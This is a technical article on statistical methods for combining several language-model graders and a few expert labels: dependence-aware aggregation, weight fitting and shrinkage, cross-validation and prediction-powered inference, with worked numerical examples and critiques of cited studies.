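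They also sorted questions into groups by difficulty and fitted separate accuracies and cut-offs to each group. The average rose from 70.0% to 74.8% when a smaller Llama model wrote the responses, but only from 87.7% to 88.7% with the larger one. The sorting relied on the answer key, so someone with few labels would have to estimate difficulty another way.

### Modelling the shared errors

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each grader's score as the result of true quality and of hidden causes that affect several graders at once, such as a bias toward long answers. The method splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the graders' scores into two parts. One part has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular pairs of graders. The other consists of a few broad patterns, each representing a hidden cause that moves many scores together. The method takes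 the strongest of these patterns as quality and weights each grader by how closely its scores follow that pattern.

For pass/fail verdicts, CARE sorts the graders into three groups that appear independent once the hidden causes are fixed. It then averages the products of three votes, one from each group, because this can separate hidden causes that pairs of votes cannot. Across 12 public benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues report up to 26.8% less error than existing ways of combining graders.

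The method still needs a way to identify which hidden cause is quality. Choosing the strongest pattern works if quality affects the scores more than anything else does. If an answer's length typically shifts a score by 5 points and its quality by only 3, the strongest pattern is length, and CARE would give the most weight to the graders most influenced by length. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and suggest using a small set of human-rated cases to choose the right pattern. They also suggest an approach that needs no labels, which is to favour a pattern that affects all graders about equally over one concentrated in a few. That would not help if every grader favoured longer answers.

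In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) describe the dependence between votes directly, using an *Ising model*. The model has a number for each grader's tendency to pass an answer and a number for how strongly each pair of graders tends to vote alike. If the pair numbers are the same for good and bad answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the best rule must also take into account which pairs of graders agree.

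Agreement between graders can help identify good answers even when each grader's vote is uninformative on its own. Suppose ten graders each toss their own coin to judge a bad answer, but all follow a single coin toss for a good one. Every grader passes half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, so its log-odds weight is zero and a method that assumes independence does no better than guessing. Yet all ten agree on every good answer and on only 1 in 512 bad ones, so the pattern of votes almost always shows whether an answer is good. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They also showed that a rule that assumes independence can keep making a constant share of errors as the number of graders grows, even if every grader is better than chance.

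This approach did better than the classical methods in tests with ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on judgments of relevance, toxicity and summaries. Its extra flexibility requires estimating many more numbers. Ten graders form 45 pairs, and separate numbers for good and bad answers make 90 pair terms. With only three graders, the votes would not provide enough information to estimate any pair terms. Three pass/fail votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and the model with independent errors already has seven to estimate: two accuracies per grader and the share of good answers.

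### Agreement compared with labels

If experts have labelled some cases, the graders' accuracies can be estimated from those labels instead of from agreement. Rozza and colleagues compared the two methods using nine small language models, which answered questions themselves instead of grading other models' answers. The 1,560 questions were mostly multiple choice, with 120 mathematics word problems. In each of ten random splits, the team used half of the questions to estimate a single accuracy for each model, converted the accuracies into log-odds weights, and tested the weighted combination on the other half. They estimated the accuracies either by running EM on the models' answers alone or by counting how often each model matched the answer key on about 780 questions.

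| Source of the weights | One answer per model | Eight sampled answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between models | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Labels | 73.3% | 76.2% |

Weights from labels and weights from agreement both clearly beat equal weights, and with eight answers per model both beat the best single model, which was right 75.0% of the time. With eight answers, agreement was ahead of labels by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.6 to 2.0 that allows for variation in the fitted weights between samples. This result shows no advantage for labels, but it doesn't rule out a small one. In pools of only three models, labels were ahead by 0.9 points on average.

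The result applies to one way of using labels, which is to measure each model's accuracy separately and put it into the log-odds formula. That formula assumes the models' errors are independent, however the accuracies are estimated. Rozza and colleagues did not test fitting the weights in the same combination directly to the labels, which could give less weight to models that repeat each other's mistakes. Three other methods in their comparison learned from the labels how to choose an answer, but they used rules other than this weighted combination. The best reached 76.7%.

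Weights inferred from agreement did well even though the models shared errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, whether or not they came from the same family. Adding a term for shared errors to the statistical model lowered accuracy by about half a point.

A likely reason is that the nine models' accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%, so errors in the estimates rarely changed their order. Results from two other label-free estimators in the same study support this. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though they overestimated every model's accuracy, by 14 points on average for one estimator and 10 for the other. Strong graders are harder to rank. GPT, Claude and Grok were almost equally accurate in the study by Hossain and colleagues,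 so their shared errors could easily determine their estimated order.

### What a few expert labels add

A few labels can distinguish a good solution from a bad one. In the jury study, the single-answer version of EM has a bad solution that treats the strongest models as the least reliable and gets only about 9% of the questions right. It fits the models' answers better than the good solution does, so comparing fit on unlabelled data would not have exposed it. Rozza and colleagues avoided it by starting from an accuracy of 60% for every model, but starting from 30% led to it in all ten splits. Ten labels are enough to distinguish a combination that is right 9% of the time from one that is right 72% of the time, with less than a 1% chance of confusing them.

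Labels can also expose an error that all the graders share, which agreement cannot. Suppose three graders judge whether an answer is convincing instead of whether it is good, and the two judgements should match in 80% of cases. If the graders independently recognise convincing answers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, their votes will have the same pattern as those of the first three graders above, and agreement will give the same estimates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Their true accuracies at judging whether an answer is good are 74%, 68% and 62%, and combining more such graders could not raise accuracy above 80%.

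With 20 expert labels, the best of these graders would be right on about 15, but its estimated accuracy predicts 18. A grader that was really 90% accurate would get 15 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, so even 20 labels would cast doubt on the estimate. They would help little in choosing the right weights, because an accuracy measured on 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and these graders are only 6 points apart.

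## Fitting weights to a small number of expert labels

Fitting a separate weight to each grader is unreliable with only a few expert labels. Each fitted weight differs from the best weight by some random amount, which adds error to every combined score. With few labels, this error can exceed the gain from unequal weights, so a plain average often does better than fitted weights.

### What each fitted weight costs

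Suppose least squares fits one weight to *n* labels. On a new case, the random miss in that weight adds about 1/*n* of the error that the best weight would leave. Fitting *k* weights adds roughly *k*/*n*. If the scores follow a bell curve around zero and the fit has no constant, the exact average is

extra error = *k* / (*n* − *k* − 1)

as a share of the mean squared error that the best weights would leave. The denominator is smaller than *n* because, in a small labelled set, some graders' scores happen to move almost together, and the fit then can't separate their weights.

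| Labels | 3 graders | 5 graders | 10 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27% | 56% | 250% |
| 30 | 12% | 21% | 53% |
| 50 | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 200 | 2% | 3% | 5% |

A constant costs about as much as one more weight. Requiring the weights to sum to one saves one.

Measuring error on the labelled set doesn't reveal this loss of accuracy, because least squares adapts the weights to the peculiarities of those labels. With 10 graders and 30 labels, the average error on the labelled set is 67% of what the best weights would leave, while the average error on new cases is 153% of it. Judging the fit by the labels used to make it would therefore underestimate its error on new cases by a factor of 2.3.

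A plain average needs no labels to set its weights. If its error is 10% higher than that of the best weights, fitting 10 weights to *n* labels is better only when 10 / (*n* − 11) is below 0.10, which takes more than 111 labels. If its error is 50% higher, 32 labels are enough. If its error is 2% higher, fitting takes more than 511 labels.

By the same formula, adding one more grader to a panel of *k* helps only if it reduces the best achievable error by a fraction greater than 1 / (*n* − *k* − 1). For an eleventh grader, that threshold is 5.3% with 30 labels and 0.5% with 200.

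These numbers assume that the labels are independent. Weaver's labelled responses came from only a handful of questions, and responses to the same question share its difficulty. These labels therefore constrain the weights much less than the same number of labels from different questions would, which may partly explain why logistic regression did so badly on them.

### The forecast combination puzzle

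Economic forecasters ran into this problem decades ago. Stock and Watson compared many ways of weighting forecasts in 2004 and found that the weights in the best schemes often depended little or not at all on the data, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). They called the repeated finding that simple averages beat fitted weights the *forecast combination puzzle*.

Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed the puzzle to estimation error. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), they showed that fitted weights can vary so much that they are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. Elliott (2011) calculated how much the best weights could gain over equal ones and found that the gain is often too small to offset the estimation error. Claeskens and colleagues (2016) treated the fitted weights as random from the start, instead of deriving the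 best weights and then estimating them. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that their analysis also supports the estimation-error explanation.

In psychology, Dawes (1979) similarly argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that an equally weighted sum of standardised predictors often predicts about as well as regression, and sometimes better, as long as each predictor has the right sign.

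Graders A, B and C are the clearest example of the puzzle because their best weights are all 1/3, so fitting can only make the result worse. If the weights must sum to one, two of them have to be estimated, and fitting them to 20 labels would raise the average error variance by 2/17, or 12%, from 12 to 13.4.

Graders E and F are a counterexample. When their errors are uncorrelated, equal weights give an error variance 56% above the best possible. Only one number needs estimating, so the extra error is 1 / (*n* − 2), and four labels are already enough for the fit to win on average. (Both examples assume that the biases are known. Estimating those takes labels too, but a plain average also needs its bias corrected.)

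So the puzzle should disappear when the graders differ a lot or there are many labels per grader. The earlier results fit this. Weights fitted to labels clearly beat equal weights in the experiment by Rozza and colleagues, which had very unequal models and hundreds of labels, while accuracy weights gained almost nothing on Kohli's panel of more similar models.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives an explanation other than estimation error. It attributes the puzzle to noise in the underlying forecasting models, which can outweigh even large differences between two sets of weights. This probably matters less for AI graders, because a ready-made language-model grader exists before anyone collects the labels, whereas economists usually have to estimate their forecasting models from limited data. The explanation would apply to graders trained on a small set of labels.

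Instability is another possible cause. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* mentions sudden changes in the economy, after which the old weights don't suit the new data. Updating a grader could have the same effect, and more labels from before the update would not help.

### Pulling the weights towards a default

*Shrinkage* is a compromise between a free fit and a plain average. It pulls the fitted weights part of the way towards a default, which makes them slightly wrong on average but much less variable.

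If two graders have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625. Weights fitted to 12 labels give 0.66 on average, which is worse than equal weights. Moving the fitted weights about 70% of the way back to 0.5 gives 0.618, which is better than either the fitted or the equal weights.

*Ridge regression* does this for any number of graders. It chooses the weights that minimise

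sum of squared errors on the labels + *λ* × sum of (weight − 1/*k*)²

where *λ* sets the strength of the pull. At zero, the result is ordinary least squares, and as *λ* grows, the weights approach 1/*k*. Standard software pulls weights towards zero instead, but a small change of variables fixes that. Put all the graders on the experts' scale, subtract their plain average from each expert label, fit an ordinary ridge regression to what remains, and add 1/*k* to every coefficient.

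Ridge most strongly shrinks the combinations of weights that the labels determine least well. If two graders give nearly the same scores, the labels determine the sum of their weights well but the difference poorly. Ridge barely changes the sum but shrinks the difference towards zero, so the two graders get similar weights instead of large weights of opposite sign.

Another remedy is to forbid negative weights. Breiman (1996), in *Stacked Regressions*, combined statistical predictors by least squares with this restriction. He fitted the weights to predictions for cases left out of the predictors' training data, a procedure known as *stacking*. Leaving cases out matters when a grader has learned from the expert labels, for example because its prompt includes labelled cases. Such a grader will look more accurate on those cases than it would on new ones, and will get too much weight. You can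 avoid this by splitting the labels into groups and preparing a version of the grader without each group. You then score each group with the version prepared without it, and fit the weights to those scores.

Ruling out negative weights prevents near-duplicates from getting huge weights of opposite sign, but it also excludes negative weights that would be useful. When the errors of E and F have a correlation of 0.75, the best non-negative choice is E alone, which has an error variance 14% higher than the best weights that can be negative. With more than nine labels, fitting weights that can be negative beats using E alone on average, provided the correlation stays the same on the target cases.

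People who use the minimum-variance formula can shrink the error covariance instead of the weights. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, replace the measured covariance by

(1 − *α*) × measured covariance + *α* × target

where the target gives all graders the same variance and no covariance. On its own, this target would produce equal weights. The earlier pair of near-duplicates shows the benefit. A small change in one standard deviation moved the first grader's weight from 1.38 to −0.45, but with *α* at 0.2, the weight moves only from 0.66 to 0.33.

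Ledoit and Wolf also gave a formula that estimates a good *α* from the data. It shrinks more when the measured entries are noisy and less when they are far from the target. However, it is designed to make the covariance matrix accurate, which isn't quite the same as making the combined score accurate.

For pass/fail verdicts, each grader's weight depends on its accuracy, so shrinkage should be applied to the accuracy. A grader that is right on all 10 labelled cases has infinite measured log-odds and would always outvote every other grader. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each grader's record. This is a Bayesian estimate that starts by assuming every accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally likely. This grader's weight becomes log(11 / 1), or 2.4.

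Adding two imaginary verdicts changes each grader's weight only slightly, pulling it towards zero. If experience suggests that graders of this type are right about 75% of the time, one could instead add 15 imaginary right verdicts and 5 wrong ones.

| Right verdicts out of 10 | Measured weight | One right and one wrong added | 15 right and 5 wrong added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 2.40 | 1.61 |
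| 8 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 4 | −0.41 | −0.34 | 0.55 |

The larger addition pulls the graders towards the same positive weight, as ridge towards equal weights does. It also stops a decent grader from getting a negative weight after a few unlucky cases. But detecting a grader whose pass and fail marks really are swapped would take many labels, so it is still worth quickly checking any grader with a very low score.

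### Choosing how much to shrink

The best amount of shrinkage depends on how far the best weights are from the default, which nobody knows in advance. *Cross-validation* estimates it from the labels. With 40 labels, the steps for ridge are:

1. Pick a few values of *λ*, from zero to one so large that the weights are equal.
2. Divide the labels at random into five groups of eight.
3. For each *λ*, fit the weights on four groups and measure the squared error on the fifth. Repeat until every group has been the fifth.
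4. Average the errors for each *λ*, choose the *λ* with the lowest average, and refit on all 40 labels.

With so few labels, the result is noisy. If errors follow a bell curve, the average of 40 squared errors has a standard error of about 22% of its value. Comparing two values of *λ* on the same cases removes much of this noise, but differences of a few percent still mean little. Averaging the results over many random divisions helps. A more cautious rule is to take the strongest shrinkage whose error is within one standard error of the lowest error, which keeps the weights near equal unless the labels clearly support unequal ones.

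Every step that uses the labels has to happen inside the cross-validation loop. Using all 40 labels to drop the worst graders or subtract their biases before cross-validating lets the held-out cases influence the fit. For the same reason, related labels, such as those for several answers to one question, should stay in the same group.

The lowest cross-validated error is also too optimistic an estimate of future error, because it is the minimum of several noisy numbers. Avoiding this bias requires either labels that weren't used to make the choice or a second loop of cross-validation around the first. Cross-validation also only estimates performance on cases like the labelled ones, so it can't show whether the labelled set has the wrong mix of cases.

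### Learned combinations of language-model graders

Experiments with AI graders mostly find that fitting helps, but much of the gain comes from putting scores on the right scale. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined ten language-model graders, each of which scored one quality of an answer, such as truthfulness or conciseness. It used 80% of 2,000 answers for fitting and the rest for testing. The labels came from language models playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the experiment measures how well graders predict other models' scores, not people's.

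| Combination | Share of variation in the labels explained |
|---|---|
| Best single grader, fixed scale | 0.353 |
| Plain average, fixed scale | 0.498 |
| Straight-line fit, apparently to the plain average | 0.544 |
| A separate curve for each grader, added together | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The neural network explains 0.08 more of the variation than the plain average, and more than half of that gain comes from rescaling the average with a straight-line fit, which estimates only a slope and a constant. That leaves about 0.03 for treating the graders separately. The rescaled average's error is about 8% higher than the neural network's. By the formula above, fitting ten linear weights would take well over 100 labels to recover a difference of that size, and Sprejer and colleagues had 1,600.

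An earlier version of the experiment by Faustino and Avalos, with 10,000 answers and eight characters, produced a much larger gap, 0.57 for a small neural network against 0.24 for the plain average. How the two versions treated scale may explain much of the difference between them, though the labels also changed.

Noisy labels limited the results more than the choice of method did. Each label in the main experiment was the opinion of one randomly chosen character. When Sprejer and colleagues instead used the average opinion of all 14 characters, the version with separate curves explained 69.5% of the variation, up from 57.5%. The learned combinations stayed fairly stable when the team distorted the graders' scales, for example by making scores too generous, while the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power.

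Sahoo and colleagues corrected a single grader instead of weighting several, but their experiment is a good test of shrinkage with few labels. Their regression summarizes the grader's comments as thousands of numbers, each with its own weight. With fewer labels than weights, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, so the fit depends on the ridge penalty. They set the penalty's strength by five-fold cross-validation. On a set of human-rated summaries, fitting to 859 labels reduced the mean squared error of the grader Prometheus from 6.35 to 2.63. Even with 86 labels, their best fitted version beat the original graders.

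However, the fitted scores ordered the summaries hardly any better than Prometheus had. Their correlation with the human ratings was 0.323, compared with 0.317 for Prometheus. A correlation that low implies that giving every summary the average human rating would have produced an error of about 2.9 or less, so nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the grader's scale. On a second dataset, the correlation rose more, from 0.197 to 0.295.

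Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, fitted weights to very few labelled problems. Their models answer questions instead of grading answers, but the estimation problem is similar. Each model answers a problem many times, and the answer with the most weighted votes wins. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. An optimisation program looks for the weights that get the most training problems right. Many sets of weights usually tie, so it picks the set that could change the most before the weighted vote got any of those problems wrong.

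On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the best single model got 90.0% right with unlimited votes. The best weights, chosen with all the answers known, got 93.3%, so weighting could gain at most one problem. On average, weights fitted to five of the problems scored slightly below the best single model, even though the test included those five.

Komiyama and colleagues also fitted weights to the 2024 problems and tested them on the 2025 ones, for each of the 165 possible groups of three models. The weighted group did at least as well as its strongest member in 106 cases and worse in the other 59. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody would know in advance which model would be strongest on the new problems. Still, the result gives little reason to expect much from fitted weights when one model is already strong and the training set has 30 problems.

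### Whether weak graders are worth keeping

A common way to save labels is to keep the few graders that score best and drop the rest. Li argues against this because a weak grader's votes can still improve the estimated probability that an answer is right. This is correct in theory. If the relation between the votes and the truth is known, an extra grader can't make the best prediction worse, because the prediction can ignore it. But when the relation has to be estimated, an extra grader adds estimation error, which can make the prediction worse.

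Li tested the idea on four benchmarks in which graders choose the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, 38 graders voted on 350 pairs. Li used half of the pairs to estimate the graders' accuracies and pool their votes into a probability, then to *calibrate* that probability with a formula that has three fitted numbers. Li tested the result on the other half using *log-loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Log-loss is zero if the true label always gets a probability of 100%, and 0.69 if it always gets 50%. The calibrated log-loss was 0.016 for all 38 graders together and 0.019 for the best five. On RewardBench 2, with 174 graders, the corresponding figures were 0.006 and 0.013.

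These log-losses are suspiciously low. Before calibration, the pooled score was right on only 73.9% of the JudgeBench pairs. Each wrong verdict has a log-loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of the calibrated verdicts can be wrong. Calibration must therefore have raised the accuracy from 73.9% to at least 97.7% while barely changing the order of the scores. Moving the cut-off between the two verdicts could do that only if almost all of the mistakes were in the same direction.

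This can happen if the data record each vote as 1 when the grader picked the better answer and 0 when it didn't. The true label is then 1 for every pair, so a calibration formula that turns every score into a probability near 100% will be right every time, however the graders voted.

Several results in the appendix point to this explanation:

- The same calibration raises a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100% accuracy on JudgeBench.
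- Temperature scaling, a method that can move probabilities towards or away from 50% but not across it, only gets the log-loss down to about 0.55. The three-number formula reaches 0.018 with just 30 labels.
- Isotonic regression, which can't reverse the order of any two scores, reaches 0.001, the lowest value possible under Li's limits on the probabilities. Li puts this down to memorising the calibration data. But even on memorised data, such a method could only get there if the scores separated the two labels perfectly or if there were just one label.
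- After calibration, the probabilities appear to lie entirely above 0.8, so the score almost never predicts a label of 0, yet it is right on at least 99.9% of pairs.

Li checked that calibration fails on random labels, where the log-loss was 0.70 to 0.75. Random labels include both values, so that check can't rule out the possibility that nearly all the real labels are the same. If they are, the difference between log-losses of 0.016 and 0.019 only shows how close each version came to predicting 100% every time. The paper never gives the share of each label, so the calibrated results are too doubtful to support keeping weak graders. The same doubt applies to Li's finding that the full panel needs fewer labels than the best five.

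The accuracies before calibration don't have this problem, and they favor dropping weak graders.

| Graders used | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| All, majority vote | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| All, weighted by estimated accuracy (log-odds) | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Best five, weighted in the same way | 79.3% | 95.9% |
| Best three, weighted in the same way | 80.3% | 95.7% |

One likely reason is that log-odds weights ignore shared errors, so many similar weak graders can outvote a few good ones. The uncalibrated log-loss on JudgeBench is 1.22, worse than always predicting 50%, as one would expect from a method that counts 38 overlapping votes as independent evidence. Weights that accounted for the overlap might make better use of the weak graders, but estimating 38 of them without constraints from 175 labels would add roughly 28% to the error, based on the formula for numerical scores.

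## Estimating an average score from several graders and few labels

Badly chosen weights give poor scores for single answers, but they can still help estimate an average, because we can use expert labels to measure and remove the combined score's average error. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI; Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) does this by averaging a grader's scores over many cases, then subtracting the grader's average error on the labelled set. Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* that survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator.

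### From one grader to a tuned weight

Grader D had a constant bias of 8 points and noise with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose experts label 100 randomly chosen answers out of 10,000 and give them 64 on average. D gives the same answers 73 on average, so it looks 9 points too high. It gives the other 9,900 answers 70 on average, so the PPI estimate is 70 − 9 = 61. The same calculation in another order is

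estimate = average label + *w* × (grader's average on unlabelled cases − grader's average on labelled cases)

with *w* = 1, which gives 64 + (70 − 73) = 61. D's scores suggest that the labelled answers happen to be 3 points better than the rest, so PPI lowers the experts' average by 3 points. D's constant bias is in both of its averages and cancels.

A weight of 1 treats the whole 3-point gap as a difference in quality, but part of it is D's noise. With many unlabelled cases, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled set, and the variance of the estimate is about

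variance of (label − *w* × score) / *n*

for *n* labels. At *w* = 1, this is the variance of D's errors divided by 100, which gives the standard error of 2 points found earlier. If true quality has a standard deviation of 15, the experts' average alone has a standard error of only 1.5. In this case PPI does worse than ignoring D.

*PPI++*, a later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, chooses the weight that makes the variance smallest. Expanding the variance gives

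variance of labels − 2*w* × covariance + *w*² × variance of scores

which is lowest when *w* is the covariance of labels and scores divided by the variance of scores. If D's errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance is 15² = 225 and the variance of D's scores is 225 + 400 = 625, so the weight is 0.36. The estimate becomes 64 − 0.36 × 3 = 62.9, and its standard error falls to 1.2. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, also give the exact weight for a limited number *N* of unlabelled cases, which is smaller by a factor of 1 + *n*/*N*. Here that changes 0.360 to 0.356.

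### One weight per grader

With several graders, each grader has its own gap between its unlabelled and labelled averages, and its own weight. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, attribute this version to Miao and colleagues (2024). The best weights for many unlabelled cases are

*w* = *G*⁻¹*c*

where *G* is the covariance table of the graders' scores and *c* lists each grader's covariance with the expert label. These are the weights from an ordinary regression of labels on scores. The constant drops out because it is the same for labelled and unlabelled cases. The lowest possible variance is

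variance of labels × (1 − *R*²) / *n*

where *R*² is the share of the variance in the labels that the best linear combination of grader scores explains. Each label is therefore worth 1 / (1 − *R*²) labels used without graders. An *R*² of 0.5 doubles the value of each label, and an *R*² of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

If the graders' errors are unrelated to quality, *R*² is the variance of quality divided by the sum of that variance and the smallest error variance that a weighted average of the graders can have. How much a second grader as noisy as D helps depends on how correlated its errors are with D's.

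| Graders | Combined error variance | *R*² | Value of each label | Standard error with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| D | 400 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 1.20 |
| D and another, error correlation 0.5 | 300 | 0.43 | 1.8 | 1.13 |
| D and another, error correlation 0 | 200 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 1.03 |

The same method can estimate the difference between two AI models. Experts score both models' answers to the same questions. For each question, the label is the difference between the two expert scores, and the grader score is the difference between the grader's two marks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this to rank automatic metrics for machine translation. Each metric's score is the squared correlation between the human and metric differences, computed for each pair of translation systems and then averaged over pairs. An average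 of 0.4 means that the metric saves about 40% of the human labels. A metric whose differences tend to be opposite to the human ones can also save labels, because the correlation is squared and the metric gets a negative weight.

### Why bad weights cause no bias

Suppose the labelled cases are a random sample and the weights don't depend on the labels. Let *μ* be the true average quality and *m* the average the combined score would have over all cases of this kind. Then

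expected estimate = expected average label + (expected unlabelled average − expected labelled average)
= *μ* + (*m* − *m*) = *μ*

The weights affect only *m*, which cancels, so any weights give the right answer on average. The second line fails if experts label some kinds of cases more than others, because the two averages then have different expected values.

Lee and Kim's simulations include a bad predictor of this kind, a crude step function fixed in advance, which they used with 50 labels among 500 cases. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates had an average error of only 0.002, and their 95% intervals contained the true average 94.6% of the time. But individual estimates were imprecise, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the labels alone and 0.23 for the best possible predictor.

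### When the same labels set the weights and correct the average

In practice the same labels usually do both jobs, so the proof no longer applies. The bias equals minus the covariance between the fitted weight and the grader's average on the labelled set. Suppose a grader's scores track quality more closely among good answers. A labelled set that happens to contain many good answers tends to produce a larger weight, and it also needs a downward correction. Downward corrections therefore tend to be larger than upward ones, which makes the estimate slightly too low on average. This bias shrinks as 1/*n*, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison.

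Intervals that are too narrow are usually a bigger problem. The usual formula uses the errors left on the labelled cases, which fitting makes too small, and leaves out the uncertainty in the weights. If scores and labels follow a bell curve and there are many unlabelled cases, fitting *k* weights to *n* labelled cases multiplies the estimate's variance by (*n* − 2) / (*n* − *k* − 2). The measured variance of the leftover errors is on average (*n* − *k* − 1) / *n* of what the best weights would leave.

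With 10 graders and 30 labels, the true variance is 1.56 times the ideal, but the measured variance is 0.63 times the ideal. An interval meant to contain the true average 95% of the time then does so a little less than 80% of the time. With 3 graders and 100 labels, it does so about 94% of the time, so the problem is minor.

By the same formula, fitted weights beat the labels alone only if *R*² is above *k* / (*n* − 2), which is 36% for 10 graders and 30 labels but 3% for 3 graders and 100 labels. PPI++ with the best possible weights is never worse than the labels alone, but with fitted weights it can be. Shrinking the weights reduces this loss.

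*Cross-fitting* keeps each label from influencing the weights applied to it. It divides the labels into groups, as cross-validation does. With 100 labels in five groups, the correction for each group uses weights fitted to the other 80 labels. The unlabelled cases get the average of the five sets of weights. The two-line proof then holds within every group, so the bias disappears, but each fit uses a fifth fewer labels.

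Lee and Kim tested cross-fitting on a harder problem than fitting a few grader weights. They simulated cases with one numerical feature and an outcome that followed a wavy curve plus noise. They predicted the outcome with a flexible curve fitted to the labels. Such a curve can follow noise much more closely than a few weights can. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average, for two wavy curves and 500 cases.

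| Labels | Curve 1, labels reused | Curve 1, cross-fitted | Curve 2, labels reused | Curve 2, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 92% | 42% | 91% |
| 100 | 84% | 94% | 70% | 93% |
| 250 | 94% | 95% | 92% | 96% |

Cross-fitting mostly repaired the intervals but didn't improve the estimates. For the second curve with 50 labels, the cross-fitted estimate had a typical error of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the labels alone. Lee and Kim conclude that cross-fitted PPI beat the labels alone in all their scenarios, but in their own results for this curve, the labels alone had the smaller error at every size from 50 to 200 labels out of 500 cases.

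They also tried reusing the labels and widening the intervals with a formula that accounts for the fit. This worked about as well. With 50 labels, 91% and 92% of the intervals contained the true average. The formula has to suit the type of predictor. For linear weights, much of the correction comes from dividing the sum of squared errors by *n* − *k* − 1 instead of *n*.

### Choosing which graders to run

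So far every grader has scored every case, which makes sense when graders cost almost nothing compared with experts. But some graders are expensive, such as large models that reason at length. Cowen-Breen and colleagues' MultiPPI is a method for deciding which graders to run together and on how many cases.

One option is a cascade. Suppose experts label 100 cases, a strong grader scores those and another 1,000, and a cheap grader scores the same 1,000 and another 10,000. The estimate adds three averages:

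- label − *w* × strong score, over the 100 labelled cases
- *w* × strong score − *v* × cheap score, over the 1,000 cases
- *v* × cheap score, over the 10,000 cases

The strong grader's expected average cancels between the first two lines, and the cheap grader's cancels between the last two, leaving the expected label. The estimator uses the expert labels to correct the strong grader's average, and the strong grader's scores to correct the cheap grader's average.

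MultiPPI searches over all arrangements of this kind. A group *g* is any set of scorers that judge the same cases, such as the experts and both graders, or the cheap grader alone. Let *n*g be the number of cases that group *g* scores. Let *C* be the covariance table of the expert labels and all the grader scores, and *C*g the part of it that belongs to the group. (*C* describes the scores themselves, while the earlier *S* described their errors.) For given numbers of cases, the best weights give an estimate whose variance is the expert label's entry in

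(sum over groups of *n*g × *C*g⁻¹)⁻¹

where each *C*g⁻¹ has zeros for scorers outside the group. Each term measures how much information a group's cases provide, and the information adds up. The optimisation chooses the numbers *n*g that make the variance as small as possible without exceeding the budget. If the numbers don't have to be whole, this is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.

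Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that, when *C* is known, no other method within the budget has a smaller worst-case mean squared error over all score distributions with covariance *C*. This includes non-linear and biased methods.

In practice *C* comes from the labelled set. If *C* is wrong but doesn't depend on the cases in the estimate, the estimate is still unbiased and only loses precision. Cowen-Breen and colleagues bound the loss by

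extra mean squared error ≤ 4 × *V* × (error in *C*) / *γ*

where *V* is the variance of the best estimate from labels alone. The error in *C* is the square root of the sum of its squared entry errors, and *γ* is the smallest variance that any weighted sum of labels and scores can have when the squared weights add up to one. The bound holds when the error in *C* is at most *γ* / 2.

This bound is of little use when graders are similar. If two graders' scores each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, *γ* is at most 0.05. The bound can guarantee an improvement over the labels alone only if the error in *C* is below a quarter of *γ*, which is at most 0.0125. With 250 labels, a single estimated variance has a typical error of about 0.09. The actual loss may be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case.

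The shrinkage estimate of Ledoit and Wolf worked best among the estimates of *C* that Cowen-Breen and colleagues tried. This is consistent with the bound, which depends on the accuracy of the whole table.

Three experiments compared MultiPPI with using the labels alone, using PPI++ with each single grader, and using PPI++ with all the graders on every case. Each experiment used 250 labels and 500,000 random trials. MultiPPI had the lowest error at every budget tested.

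The first experiment estimated how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to a version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as graders. MultiPPI used mostly Flash at small budgets and both graders at large ones. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because its verdicts correlated no more strongly with the human votes than Flash's did.

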